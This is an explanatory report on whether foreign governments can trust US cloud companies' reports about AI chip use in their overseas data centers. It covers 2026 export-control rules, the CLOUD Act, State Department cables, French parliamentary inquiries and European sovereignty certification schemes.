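# Whether other governments can trust what US cloud companies report about their foreign data centers

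## What the companies report about foreign data centers, and to whom

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that rent computing power to customers over a network. All four run data centers outside the United States, and many of these now hold the specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's, that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. The US government restricts exports of the most powerful of these chips and has also come to care about who uses them after they arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, now collects reports about this use from companies that ship chips or seek licenses for them.

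Other governments have reasons to want the same facts. A host state, the country where a data center stands, may want to know whether a foreign army is training models there. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, China would want to know whether American companies were keeping to the limit abroad, and so would neutral states, those bound to neither side in AI policy. Each of these governments would be a verifier, a body that wants to check a claim about computing it cannot observe itself. Whether an American company's reports could help depends first on what they contain and who can read them.

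### Four different claims

A compliance attestation is a company's formal statement that its data centers, customers or workloads meet stated rules. A workload is a computing job, such as training a model or running one for users. Some attestations are much harder to make honestly than others. Suppose a firm registered in Kuala Lumpur rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a month from an American cloud company's data center in the Malaysian state of Johor.

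The cloud company can report who the customer is from a contract, a bank account and a corporate register, though a chain of shell companies may hide a parent company in Shenzhen. It can also report how much computing the customer used, since it bills for that use. For example, 1,000 chips used for thirty days come to 720,000 chip-hours.

It is harder for a cloud company to determine what kind of job ran on the chips, because the same hardware can train a new model, answer users' questions with an old one or rank products for an online shop. The company may have little evidence beyond the customer's word and outward signs such as the pattern of traffic between machines.

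The hardest claim for a company to make with confidence is that no barred training took place, because one undetected job makes it false. The company would need to know who used every chip, how much computing each customer used and what kind of job they ran, including customers who rent through a reseller. A company that reports that nobody broke a rule when somebody did has issued a false clean report, and it can do so without lying if it did not know about the violation.

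### What Washington receives

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS asked for very little. In 2009 and again in 2014, it took the position that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). US export controls therefore did not bar a data center in a third country from renting advanced chips to a Chinese company that could not buy them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, which would have been a workload report in the full sense. The proposal was not yet final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

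The US government has also used export licenses, the best known of which are Microsoft's for the United Arab Emirates. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let the company bring in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025. He said both sets of licenses came with conditions on cybersecurity and other protections for the technology, and that the later conditions were stricter. BIS does not publish individual licenses, so outsiders know that conditions exist, but not which facts about customers or workloads Microsoft has to report under them, or how often.

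Microsoft also has an assurance agreement with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose earlier ties to Chinese suppliers had worried American officials. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about how they would protect the technology. Microsoft says these include checks on who G42's customers are. Smith told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could seek financial penalties against G42 for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London, so in practice much of the enforcement falls to Microsoft. Because the Emirati government also receives assurances, the agreement comes closer than the other arrangements to serving a host state. But public descriptions of it concern security practices and mention no regular flow of workload records to Abu Dhabi.

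The first of the two BIS rules of 2026 took effect on January 15 and concerns chips going to China itself. BIS now reviews applications to export chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, whereas it previously presumed that it would refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). To qualify, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users (customers who would rent the chips over a network) if they or their ultimate parent companies are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advises exporters to compile these lists with their other know-your-customer papers.

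The names identify the intended users of the chips, but BIS receives them indirectly. The exporter gets them from the buyer or another party to the deal, then reports them to BIS. Because they are collected before the chips leave the United States, they don't show who later logged in. Another condition comes closer to covering workloads, but it concerns a promise about future conduct. The exporter must verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

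BIS may use any method it thinks appropriate to confirm what applicants certify. It also requires an independent laboratory to test the chips' technical specifications, but it doesn't require an independent party to check the list of users. The rule covers only exports to China and Macau, so it produces no user lists for an American company's data centers in Malaysia or the Emirates.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

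The second rule does cover those data centers. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting in third countries. (A recent executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.) The rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two relevant license requirements. One depends on who the data center's customers are, and the other on the country where the chips are going.

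The customer requirement applies worldwide. A company needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing to a company based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. Group D:5 is the US list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement also applies when a data center takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

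How much is significant? Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. To find a chip's TPP, one takes the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

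1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is thus about 760 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives a consistent figure from an earlier rule, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. Fewer chips are needed with newer hardware. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

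This is a small installation for a hyperscaler. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so Microsoft's first 21,500 A100-equivalents in the Emirates total about 107 million TPP, nine times the threshold. An installation at the threshold is not trivial for a customer, though. If 760 H100s ran for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a reasonable rate for a large training run, they would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

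TPP, however, measures speed rather than the total computing done over time. A customer using 700 H100s for a year stays below 12 million TPP, while one using 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first does about forty-five times as much computing. A company can therefore comply fully with the threshold without its compliance records showing a verifier how much computing went into a training run.

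The threshold also counts computing across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each give a Chinese customer 400 H100s would together exceed the limit if they are linked in this sense. Hyperscalers routinely connect their sites, so how much the threshold covers depends heavily on how BIS reads the definition. It is also unclear whether BIS would count each customer separately or add customers together, because the preamble refers both to computing for "an entity" and to computing for "companies". Ten Chinese customers with 100 chips each would be under the limit if counted separately but over it if added together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the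 method of adding up computing among the key issues on which industry should consider commenting. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the terms may still change.

One exemption from the customer requirement allows computing without a license if it serves commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the computing must serve such systems exclusively, and the parties must meet reporting requirements. For this exemption, the US government relies on a claim about workloads that is hard to verify, because a chip used to rank videos can also train a language model later the same day.

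The country requirement treats US companies differently from others. Companies now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with someone who was not supposed to get them, to be higher than normal. The license requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, on condition of reporting. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Johor, Malaysia, without a license, while a Malaysian competitor could not. The customer requirement still applies to Amazon if it wants to rent more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company.

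According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, meaning whoever ships or hands over the chips. That may be the hyperscaler, when it moves its own servers from Singapore to Johor, but it could equally be the chip seller or the server manufacturer. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investor newsletter, places the duty in section 743.10 of the export regulations and describes the reports as monthly, with the first cycle beginning on December 1, 2026. The official text confirms that BIS amended part 743, which covers special reporting, but a newsletter is weak evidence for the schedule.

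A shipper's report can establish that a number of chips went to a particular company in a particular country, but the shipper cannot know what ran on them a year later. Shippers file these reports as a condition of being exempt from a license, so the reports exist only where a license would otherwise be required. The country requirement therefore produces no reports on an American company's data centers in Germany or Japan. There the company has to examine its customers and apply for a license if a Chinese one grows too large. If none does, the company files nothing, and the lack of a filing is the only sign that it complied.

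### What other governments receive

Under the January rule, the user lists go to BIS, and the November reports are likewise a condition of an American exemption. Both rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the Commerce Department to withhold from the public what it collects through license applications and reporting requirements, unless the Secretary finds that release would serve the national interest. The department could choose to brief a friendly government, but neither rule gives that government a right to the reports.

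In the preamble to the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and would consider penalties against them, including import restrictions and new license requirements. Malaysia could therefore be penalized for events in its data centers that the US government learned about from reports Malaysia never saw.

Instead, these governments mostly get documents that cloud companies produce for their customers, most commonly security audits. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm tests whether a cloud company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality work as described, often over several months. A certificate under the international standard ISO 27001 attests that the company has a sound system for managing information security. Germany and Singapore have their own cloud security schemes. All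 of these concern how well the company protects its customers' data, and an auditor may well check who can enter a building or read a disk. None of them shows who the company's other customers are, how much computing they used or what they were running. If anything, they encourage companies to keep this information hidden, because strong confidentiality controls prevent others from seeing customers' jobs.

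Microsoft, Google and Amazon also publish transparency reports with counts of the government demands they receive for customer data. These reports are useful to a ministry that worries about its own files. They do not cover computing, so none of the four claims appears in them. Secrecy orders, which forbid a company to reveal a demand, also limit what it can disclose about any single case.

Contracts go further in one respect, because a company can be sued for breaking them. A government that buys cloud services can obtain promises to keep its data in a given region, to notify it of other states' demands for the data where the law allows, and to contest some of those demands in court. In 2020, Microsoft promised its public-sector and business customers in the European Union that it would challenge every government request for their data where it had a lawful basis to do so. The buyer also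 receives detailed bills that show who used the service and how much, but only for its own account. A ministry in Jakarta knows how many chip-hours it bought last month but nothing about other customers in the same data center. Cloud contracts usually forbid illegal uses as well, but the customer makes that promise to the cloud company, and the host state is not a party to it.

Some governments have used their own laws to learn more. In the European Union, operators of all but the smallest data centers must report figures such as energy use and installed power. An analyst could use these figures to estimate an upper limit on the computing inside. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission when training passes 10²⁵ operations. This notice does cover training, but it comes from the developer, not the cloud company, and concerns models meant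 for the European market. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether one importer, Speedmatrix, had lawfully re-exported its chips. Such permits help a host government find out where chips have gone, but not what they were used for while in the country.

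No published arrangement appears to give a foreign government the workload reports themselves. Host states can currently do little more than ask questions, as Singapore's ministries did after the November rule when they consulted the affected companies and discussed the rule's scope with American officials.

### The CLOUD Act

Promises to keep data in one region are also subject to an American statute, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which grew out of a drug investigation. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails in a Microsoft account. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Dublin, where it stored them. The company lost in the trial court and won on appeal in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case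 in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Court ruled. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot.

The CLOUD Act settled the point in the government's favor. A provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce the communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. If a company in Washington State can retrieve a file from a server in Dublin, it has control of the file and cannot refuse to produce it because the server is abroad. That may be true even if a foreign subsidiary formally owns the server, as long as the parent can obtain the file. American authorities still need a warrant or another legal order appropriate to the data they want. Customer records can show who rented computing and how much, so the US government can use these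 orders to learn facts that no company has volunteered.

A provider can challenge such an order on ordinary grounds, for instance that it is too broad. The CLOUD Act also lets the provider file a special motion within 14 days if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and that compliance would create a material risk of breaking a foreign country's law. The judge then weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider might face abroad, and whether investigators could get the information another way.

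But the provider can file the motion only if the foreign law is that of a country with a data-access agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia were the first to bring such agreements into force. If the customer is in a country without one, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine that lets American judges give weight to other countries' laws but leaves them free to decide that American interests outweigh those laws.

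## The case for trusting the companies' reports

The US government thinks other countries have misread the CLOUD Act. On November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to defend the law to foreign officials by December 19. Reuters saw the cable and reported on it a week later, but the State Department has not released it. Rubio's arguments are almost entirely about who can access customers' data, so the case for trust needs a separate argument that American cloud companies would report truthfully on the computing in their data centers.

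### Rubio's cable

The immediate cause was commercial. European efforts to rely less on American technology were growing, and large banks in Europe and Asia planned to spend more on bringing data back in-house or cutting their use of American clouds, according to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site retelling the Reuters report. President Trump's threats of tariffs, sanctions and even seizures of territory had made European governments more nervous about depending on American technology.

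Rubio complained that governments were using the CLOUD Act to justify shutting American providers out of contracts. He cited SecNumCloud, a French security certification meant partly to shield data from foreign legal demands, and the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission proposed that act on June 3, and EU governments aim to adopt it in the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). Washington therefore still has time to influence it. Rubio also pointed to debates in Malaysia as a sign that concern about the CLOUD Act was spreading beyond Europe.

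According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), the cable is at least Rubio's fourth in a year defending American technology companies against foreign regulation. In an earlier cable, Rubio told diplomats to counter the idea that Washington could switch off American technology abroad, as Stanciuc reported in July in *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026).

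The cable gave diplomats three arguments. One is that the Justice Department oversees American demands for data and courts review them. These safeguards do constrain investigators, who need a warrant to read the contents of an email account. A judge issues one only if there is probable cause to believe the account holds evidence of a crime. Microsoft's case over the emails in Dublin also showed that a company can resist its own government in open court and win at least one ruling. But the safeguards Rubio described apply to criminal investigations, while American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data under other laws. Review by an American judge also does not address the concern behind SecNumCloud, which a French official told Reuters exists to keep foreign authorities from taking European data outside European legal procedures.

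Rubio also argued, correctly, that many countries have similar laws. Since August 2026, for example, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it. Americans can find such laws as alarming as Europeans find the CLOUD Act. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, urged the US government to find out whether a Canadian bill would let Canada demand that Apple and Google help surveil Americans. Rubio's argument is a fair reply to anyone who treats the United States as uniquely intrusive, but it gives a verifier no reason to believe an American company's report. If anything, it suggests that a French or Canadian company's report would raise the same doubts.

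The last argument is that the CLOUD Act differs from China's data laws, which Rubio said compel companies to turn over data without due process or a right of appeal. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 does require organizations to support state intelligence work, and Chinese police can approve their own searches without a judge. No Chinese cloud company is known to have publicly sued its government over a demand for foreign customers' data, as Microsoft did.

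The comparison is part of a wider campaign. In a February cable opposing data sovereignty laws, the State Department accused China of packaging attractive infrastructure projects with data policies that gave it access to foreign data for surveillance (CP24, 2026). The Chinese embassy replied that Beijing had always taken data security seriously. On November 30, the US government issued an advisory telling companies that six Chinese decrees had expanded Beijing's power to punish them for obeying American law. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, rejected the advisory and said that sovereign countries had a legitimate right to improve such laws, according to Prokerala's *Rubio says Beijing's new laws could force American firms to choose*. Rubio defended the advisory on December 2, saying that companies might have to choose between the two countries' laws.

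The comparison with China is more useful to some governments than to others. A host state choosing between Microsoft and Alibaba for its health records has good reason to care which country's courts are more independent. Even then, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that allies see a US government with no comprehensive privacy law defending an openness that American companies profit from. A state that already has a Microsoft data center and wants to know what is running inside it learns little from the fact that China's laws are worse.

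### What the companies promise

The companies add promises of their own. Microsoft's 2020 pledge to challenge government requests for European customers' data is notable because it commits the company to litigation that most customers could never afford. In April 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also promised that the company would contest in court any government's order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This second promise addresses the fear of losing service rather than the fear of having files read.

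Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes a more limited commitment in its customer agreement. Customers choose the regions where AWS stores their content, and AWS promises not to move it elsewhere and to tell them about government orders. ConductAtlas' *Data Privacy and Content Storage Controls*, a third-party record of the agreement, shows that AWS may still move content if the law requires it, and may keep an order from the customer if the law prohibits disclosure.

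The companies have also put Europeans in charge of some European operations. Smith said that a board made up only of European nationals, working under European law, would oversee Microsoft's European data centers. Staff living in Europe also approve and monitor remote access by Microsoft engineers elsewhere. AWS opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own German companies and managers who are EU citizens. A spokesperson said that not even AWS employees could access customers' data there, according to The Register's *AWS parades orgs that took up its offer for Euro Sovereign Cloud*. Oracle sells a European cloud run by EU residents. In France, a subsidiary of the defense company Thales operates a cloud that uses Google's technology.

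Local staff could help keep reports honest as well as protect privacy. An engineer in Frankfurt who sees a false report go out can tell a German regulator and is protected by German employment law. However, none of the companies presents its European staff as a safeguard against false reporting, and the arrangements do not extend to Johor or Abu Dhabi.

Encryption is the most technical of the assurances. A provider normally encrypts stored data and manages the key, so it can decrypt the data if a court orders it to. If the customer keeps the key on its own equipment, the provider can hand over only encrypted data. This protection is strongest for stored data, because a computer normally has to decrypt data to train a model on it.

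If a cloud company cannot read its customers' files, that helps a customer who fears American investigators, but it may make workload reports worse. The company cannot check whether the files are medical scans or the training data for a forbidden model. It is hard to see how AWS could both claim that its employees see nothing and vouch for what customers are doing on the evidence of their files.

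### The published counts

Microsoft and AWS also publish figures to show how rarely American authorities obtain foreign business data. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* reports zero disclosures to the US government of business or government customers' content stored outside the United States since AWS began reporting the statistic in 2020.

Microsoft's number is above zero. The table combines Microsoft's *MSFT GRR Enterprise One Pager H1 2024*, a summary of its half-yearly report on government requests, with the three editions since, the latest covering the second half of 2025. The requests come from law enforcement around the world.

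| Period | Requests for business customers' data | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US law enforcement | Of those, in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| Second half of 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| First half of 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| Second half of 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

The European customer in the first half of 2025 was a contractor of the US government. In the latest period, Microsoft had to disclose some information in 94 of the 190 cases. In 45 of them it had to disclose the content of customers' data, and 31 of those 45 involved American law enforcement. None of the content belonged to business, public or educational customers of Azure, the Microsoft service that rents out computing power. The Azure count is the figure closest to AI training, and there was one such disclosure in the first half of 2024 and one in the first half of 2025.

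Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* gives a more flattering number. It puts disclosures of foreign business content to US law enforcement at 0.008 percent of all the demands Microsoft receives, or fewer than one in 10,000. But that total includes demands about consumers, which are far more common. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 demands for consumer data from American law enforcement alone, and 115 of those were warrants for content stored outside the United States. Measured against requests for business data only, the four periods give 14 foreign customers for 697 requests:

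14 ÷ 697 ≈ 2 percent

That is still only 14 in two years, from a company with a vast number of business customers. A foreign bank that worries about an American prosecutor getting its files can reasonably find that reassuring.

These figures offer less reassurance to a government that wants to know about computing, because nearly all of them concern content, meaning what is in the customer's emails and files. A workload report would mostly contain other information, such as the customer's name and the number of chip-hours it bought. AWS's figure of zero does not cover such records. In 49 cases in the latest half-year, Microsoft disclosed only non-content data, such as subscriber details and connection logs, but it does not state in its summary how many of those customers were foreign.

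### Why lying would be expensive

American business groups want Europe to extend trust more generally. Heiber (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, argued that corporate nationality alone should not exclude a supplier, since the United States itself relies on European companies for sensitive work. Leonardo DRS, which has an Italian parent, develops key components for American ballistic missile submarines, and France's Thales supplies covers and biometric systems for electronic passports. But Washington backs its trust in allied companies with oversight. Foreign-owned contractors that do classified work in the United States must accept measures to limit the foreign parent's influence, often including American citizens with security clearances on the board, and government inspectors check on them.

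Without inspection, a foreign government would have to rely on the companies' incentives. These are considerable. Suppose Microsoft knew that a customer was using 800 H100s for forbidden training and filed a clean report to keep the business. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a year's rent would be:

800 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $21 million

Microsoft took in about $137 billion outside the United States in the year to June 2025, nearly half its revenue. If being caught lying cost it 5 percent of one year's foreign sales, it would lose about $6.9 billion, more than 300 times the rent. On those numbers, lying would pay only if the chance of getting caught were below about 0.3 percent.

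It would be hard to keep the chance that low, since salespeople, engineers, billing staff and lawyers all handle a large customer. If *n* people know about the lie and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one of 50 people talks is about 39 percent, and even with five people it is about 5 percent. The true figures may be lower, because this calculation treats people as independent, and colleagues share a culture and often the same confidentiality agreements. But some would have a financial reason to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, which can include cases where a company misled its investors.

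Audited accounts help too, though less than one might expect. To hide a customer entirely, a company would have to conceal the payments or attribute them to someone else, and an outside auditor compares revenue with contracts and invoices. But auditors look for errors big enough to matter to investors, and a common rule of thumb puts that threshold at 5 percent of pre-tax profit. For Microsoft that was roughly $6 billion in the same year, so an auditor could easily miss $21 million. The company could also record the payment correctly and lie only about what the customer did with the chips, which a financial audit would not examine. Security audits do not cover what financial audits miss either, even in the machine-readable format AWS has offered since June 2026.

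American law also deters lying, because a deliberately false statement to BIS about exports is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A host state that received a copy of a company's report to BIS would benefit from that deterrent. If the company wrote a separate statement for Malaysia's trade ministry, Malaysia would probably have to rely on its own laws to punish a lie.

These arguments apply to a company that knows the truth and is tempted to lie for money. They do not help when a customer has deceived the company, and the company's incentives change if the US government wants the truth hidden.

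Microsoft's counts offer a little direct evidence of candor. The company has a strong commercial interest in telling Europeans that it never gives their data to the US government, yet it reported doing so once in each half of 2025. These admissions risked little, however, because each involved only one customer, and outsiders cannot check whether the counts are complete.

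## The objection that no promise survives US jurisdiction

Many European critics of American cloud companies accept that the companies mean what they say, but argue that good faith stops mattering once a government with power over a company gives it an order. Whatever a director in Paris promises, the parent company in Washington State still has to obey American judges. This view is strongest in France and now shapes a proposed EU law. It has also gained support in Asia since June 2026, when the White House briefly cut foreigners off from two leading AI models.

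### Microsoft under oath

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He replied, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee that"), according to the inquiry's summary, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*.

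Carniaux added that it had never happened. He said Microsoft examined every American request closely but had to comply unless the request was formally unfounded. It also needed permission from the American authorities to tell the customer, according to heise's *Not sovereign*.

The senators gave more weight to the missing guarantee than to the clean record. They called the government's choice of Microsoft to host France's health data platform a clear error, if not a political failing. They also recommended that every public contract for cloud hosting include a clause stating that the provider is not subject to foreign extraterritorial laws. Their emphasis was reasonable, because the clean record comes from years when France and the United States were allies and most American demands concerned ordinary crimes. It is weak evidence of what Washington would order if, for example, a foreign government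 were using a company's records to check whether the United States was complying with an AI treaty.

At a second inquiry, in the National Assembly, the rapporteur Cyrielle Chatelain put a similar question to Microsoft, Google and AWS on May 13, 2026. She asked whether they were legally required to hand over data once a judge had upheld an American demand. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft contested such demands in court and had never disclosed French public-sector data (transcript, Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). For private companies, she said, there had been one case in three years. (Microsoft's published counts show one European customer in each half of 2025, so she may have been speaking only of France.) When Chatelain pressed her, de Bilbao said she was not a specialist and offered a written answer.

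Arnaud David of AWS called the question hypothetical, saying AWS had never handed over such data and could not technically read much of it. Only Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google said plainly that his company cooperated with judges, whether German, Chilean or American. Chatelain took the other companies' failure to answer as a yes.

She was probably right, since it is hard to imagine an American company planning to defy a final judgment of an American court. Microsoft has promised in contracts with European governments and the European Commission to fight any order suspending its European cloud, but it has also prepared for losing. Brad Smith has explained what would happen in that case. *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin, 2026) describes arrangements with European partners to keep services running and backup copies of Microsoft's code in Switzerland.

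The deputies also heard an example of US law restricting a European's access to an American service. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, is under US sanctions. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, asked whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even for private use. Google's representative confirmed that he could not. Latombe and Chatelain's final report in July, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (2026), found that the companies' legal and technical guarantees were not enough to remove the risk of disclosure, and called immunity from extraterritorial law necessary.

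### Ownership rules

France's SecNumCloud certificate had already turned this view into a rule about who may own the provider. Version 3.2 of the requirements, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI issued in March 2022, mainly added protection against non-European law, as the revision history in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) shows. Companies headquartered outside the European Union or dependent on non-European capital can no longer qualify, according to *The SecNumCloud repository 3.2, in plain English*, a guide by Cloud Temple, a French cloud company that benefits from the rule.

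Under the ownership test, no single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the provider's capital or voting rights, and together such shareholders may not hold more than 39 percent. They also may not have a veto or appoint most of the board. Any non-European subcontractor must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. A certified provider can therefore have American shareholders and run American software, as long as the Americans do not control the provider.

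Since 2021, French ministries that put sensitive data in a commercial cloud have had to choose a certified provider, and a law of May 2024 gave this rule statutory force. Compliance has been uneven. The Sénat inquiry found that the education ministry awarded a large contract for Microsoft products without first getting the required approval from the state's digital directorate. A Sénat committee later narrowed a bill on the hosting of public data, partly because some local authorities would have struggled with the cost and the technical work, according to Sénat records.

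The European Commission now wants a graded version of the rule for the whole EU. Under its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, public bodies would choose among four levels of assurance according to the sensitivity of their data. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), level 1 only requires a provider to store and process data inside the EU, which the big American companies already do. Level 2 also requires the provider to show that it is independent of non-EU governments and to be open about its software supply chain. Whether Microsoft could qualify for level 2 would depend on how strictly officials read "independent".

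Level 3 is open only to providers owned and controlled from within the EU, and it has further criteria such as the citizenship of staff. That rules out Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle under their present ownership. Level 4 is for the most sensitive work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the proposal, has acknowledged that American providers would find some of the highest levels hard to reach because of their obligations under US law. The act is still a proposal and needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

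A French ministry can tell from a SecNumCloud certificate which countries' courts can give orders to the company holding its files, but like other security certificates, it does not cover other customers' workloads. A government that wanted reports on those workloads would have to demand them separately, though SecNumCloud's ownership rule might affect how much it could trust them.

### American software with a French operator

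The ownership rules favor clouds that a local company runs under license from an American one. The leading certified example is S3NS, the Thales subsidiary that runs Google's cloud technology. Google holds 5 percent of S3NS, far below the 24 percent limit, and has an observer's seat on its board with no vote or veto. S3NS obtained its SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025, after about five years of work. The certificate covers computing infrastructure, software platforms and containers (a standard way to package programs so they run on different machines). In a decision of the same scope, valid for three years, ANSSI (2025) attests that the service offers protection from non-European law.

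S3NS limits Google's role in software updates. Google leaves each update or new service on a secure server, which its representative called a quarantine zone. Thales has access to the source code and decides whether and when to install an update. It has also put its own layers of security around Google's software, which Google cannot get into. Geraud de Lescazes told the deputies that Google did not know what happened to an update after dropping it off.

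Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Bleu, a company created by Orange and Capgemini. Microsoft owns no part of Bleu and supplies only the technology. As of May 2026, Bleu had not yet obtained the SecNumCloud certificate.

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud teams have the full source code and can run the service if Europe is cut off from the rest of the world. AWS also promises customers 12 months' notice before ending the service. But Amazon still owns it, and keeping a copy of the code in Europe does not exempt Amazon from US court orders to produce records under its control.

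The Commission has already bought cloud services that run on American software. In April 2026, a consortium that uses S3NS and is led by the Belgian telecom company Proximus won one of four contracts worth up to €180 million in total. Lascano Tribin reports that the other three winners built their services around European technology and received higher sovereignty ratings. The Commission evidently thinks local ownership removes much of the risk from American jurisdiction, but not all of it.

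### The "kill switch" dispute

European concern about American control grew sharply in the summer of 2026. On June 12, the Trump administration cited national security and barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic abruptly suspended both models worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode had shown that "the US holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies", according to Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk* (2026). Asian technology executives used the disruption to promote their own products.

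Rubio replied in a July 16 cable that "there is no government 'magic button'". He wrote that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or asking for 30 days of testing before a release, did not amount to a kill switch. This is fair if a kill switch means a device for turning off foreign computers remotely, but the critics' point does not depend on such a device. The US government gave an order and Anthropic obeyed it, even though that meant cutting off paying customers around the world. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sympathized with the safety reasons for the restrictions. But he thought the State Department would have a hard time persuading other countries, because the administration so often used tariffs and sanctions against friendly ones.

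The June 2026 episode showed that an American company would obey a sudden order against its commercial interests. It is weaker evidence that a company would falsify its reports. Customers notice almost immediately when a company cuts off a service, but a false report works only if nobody notices, and the company may have to keep up the lie for years.

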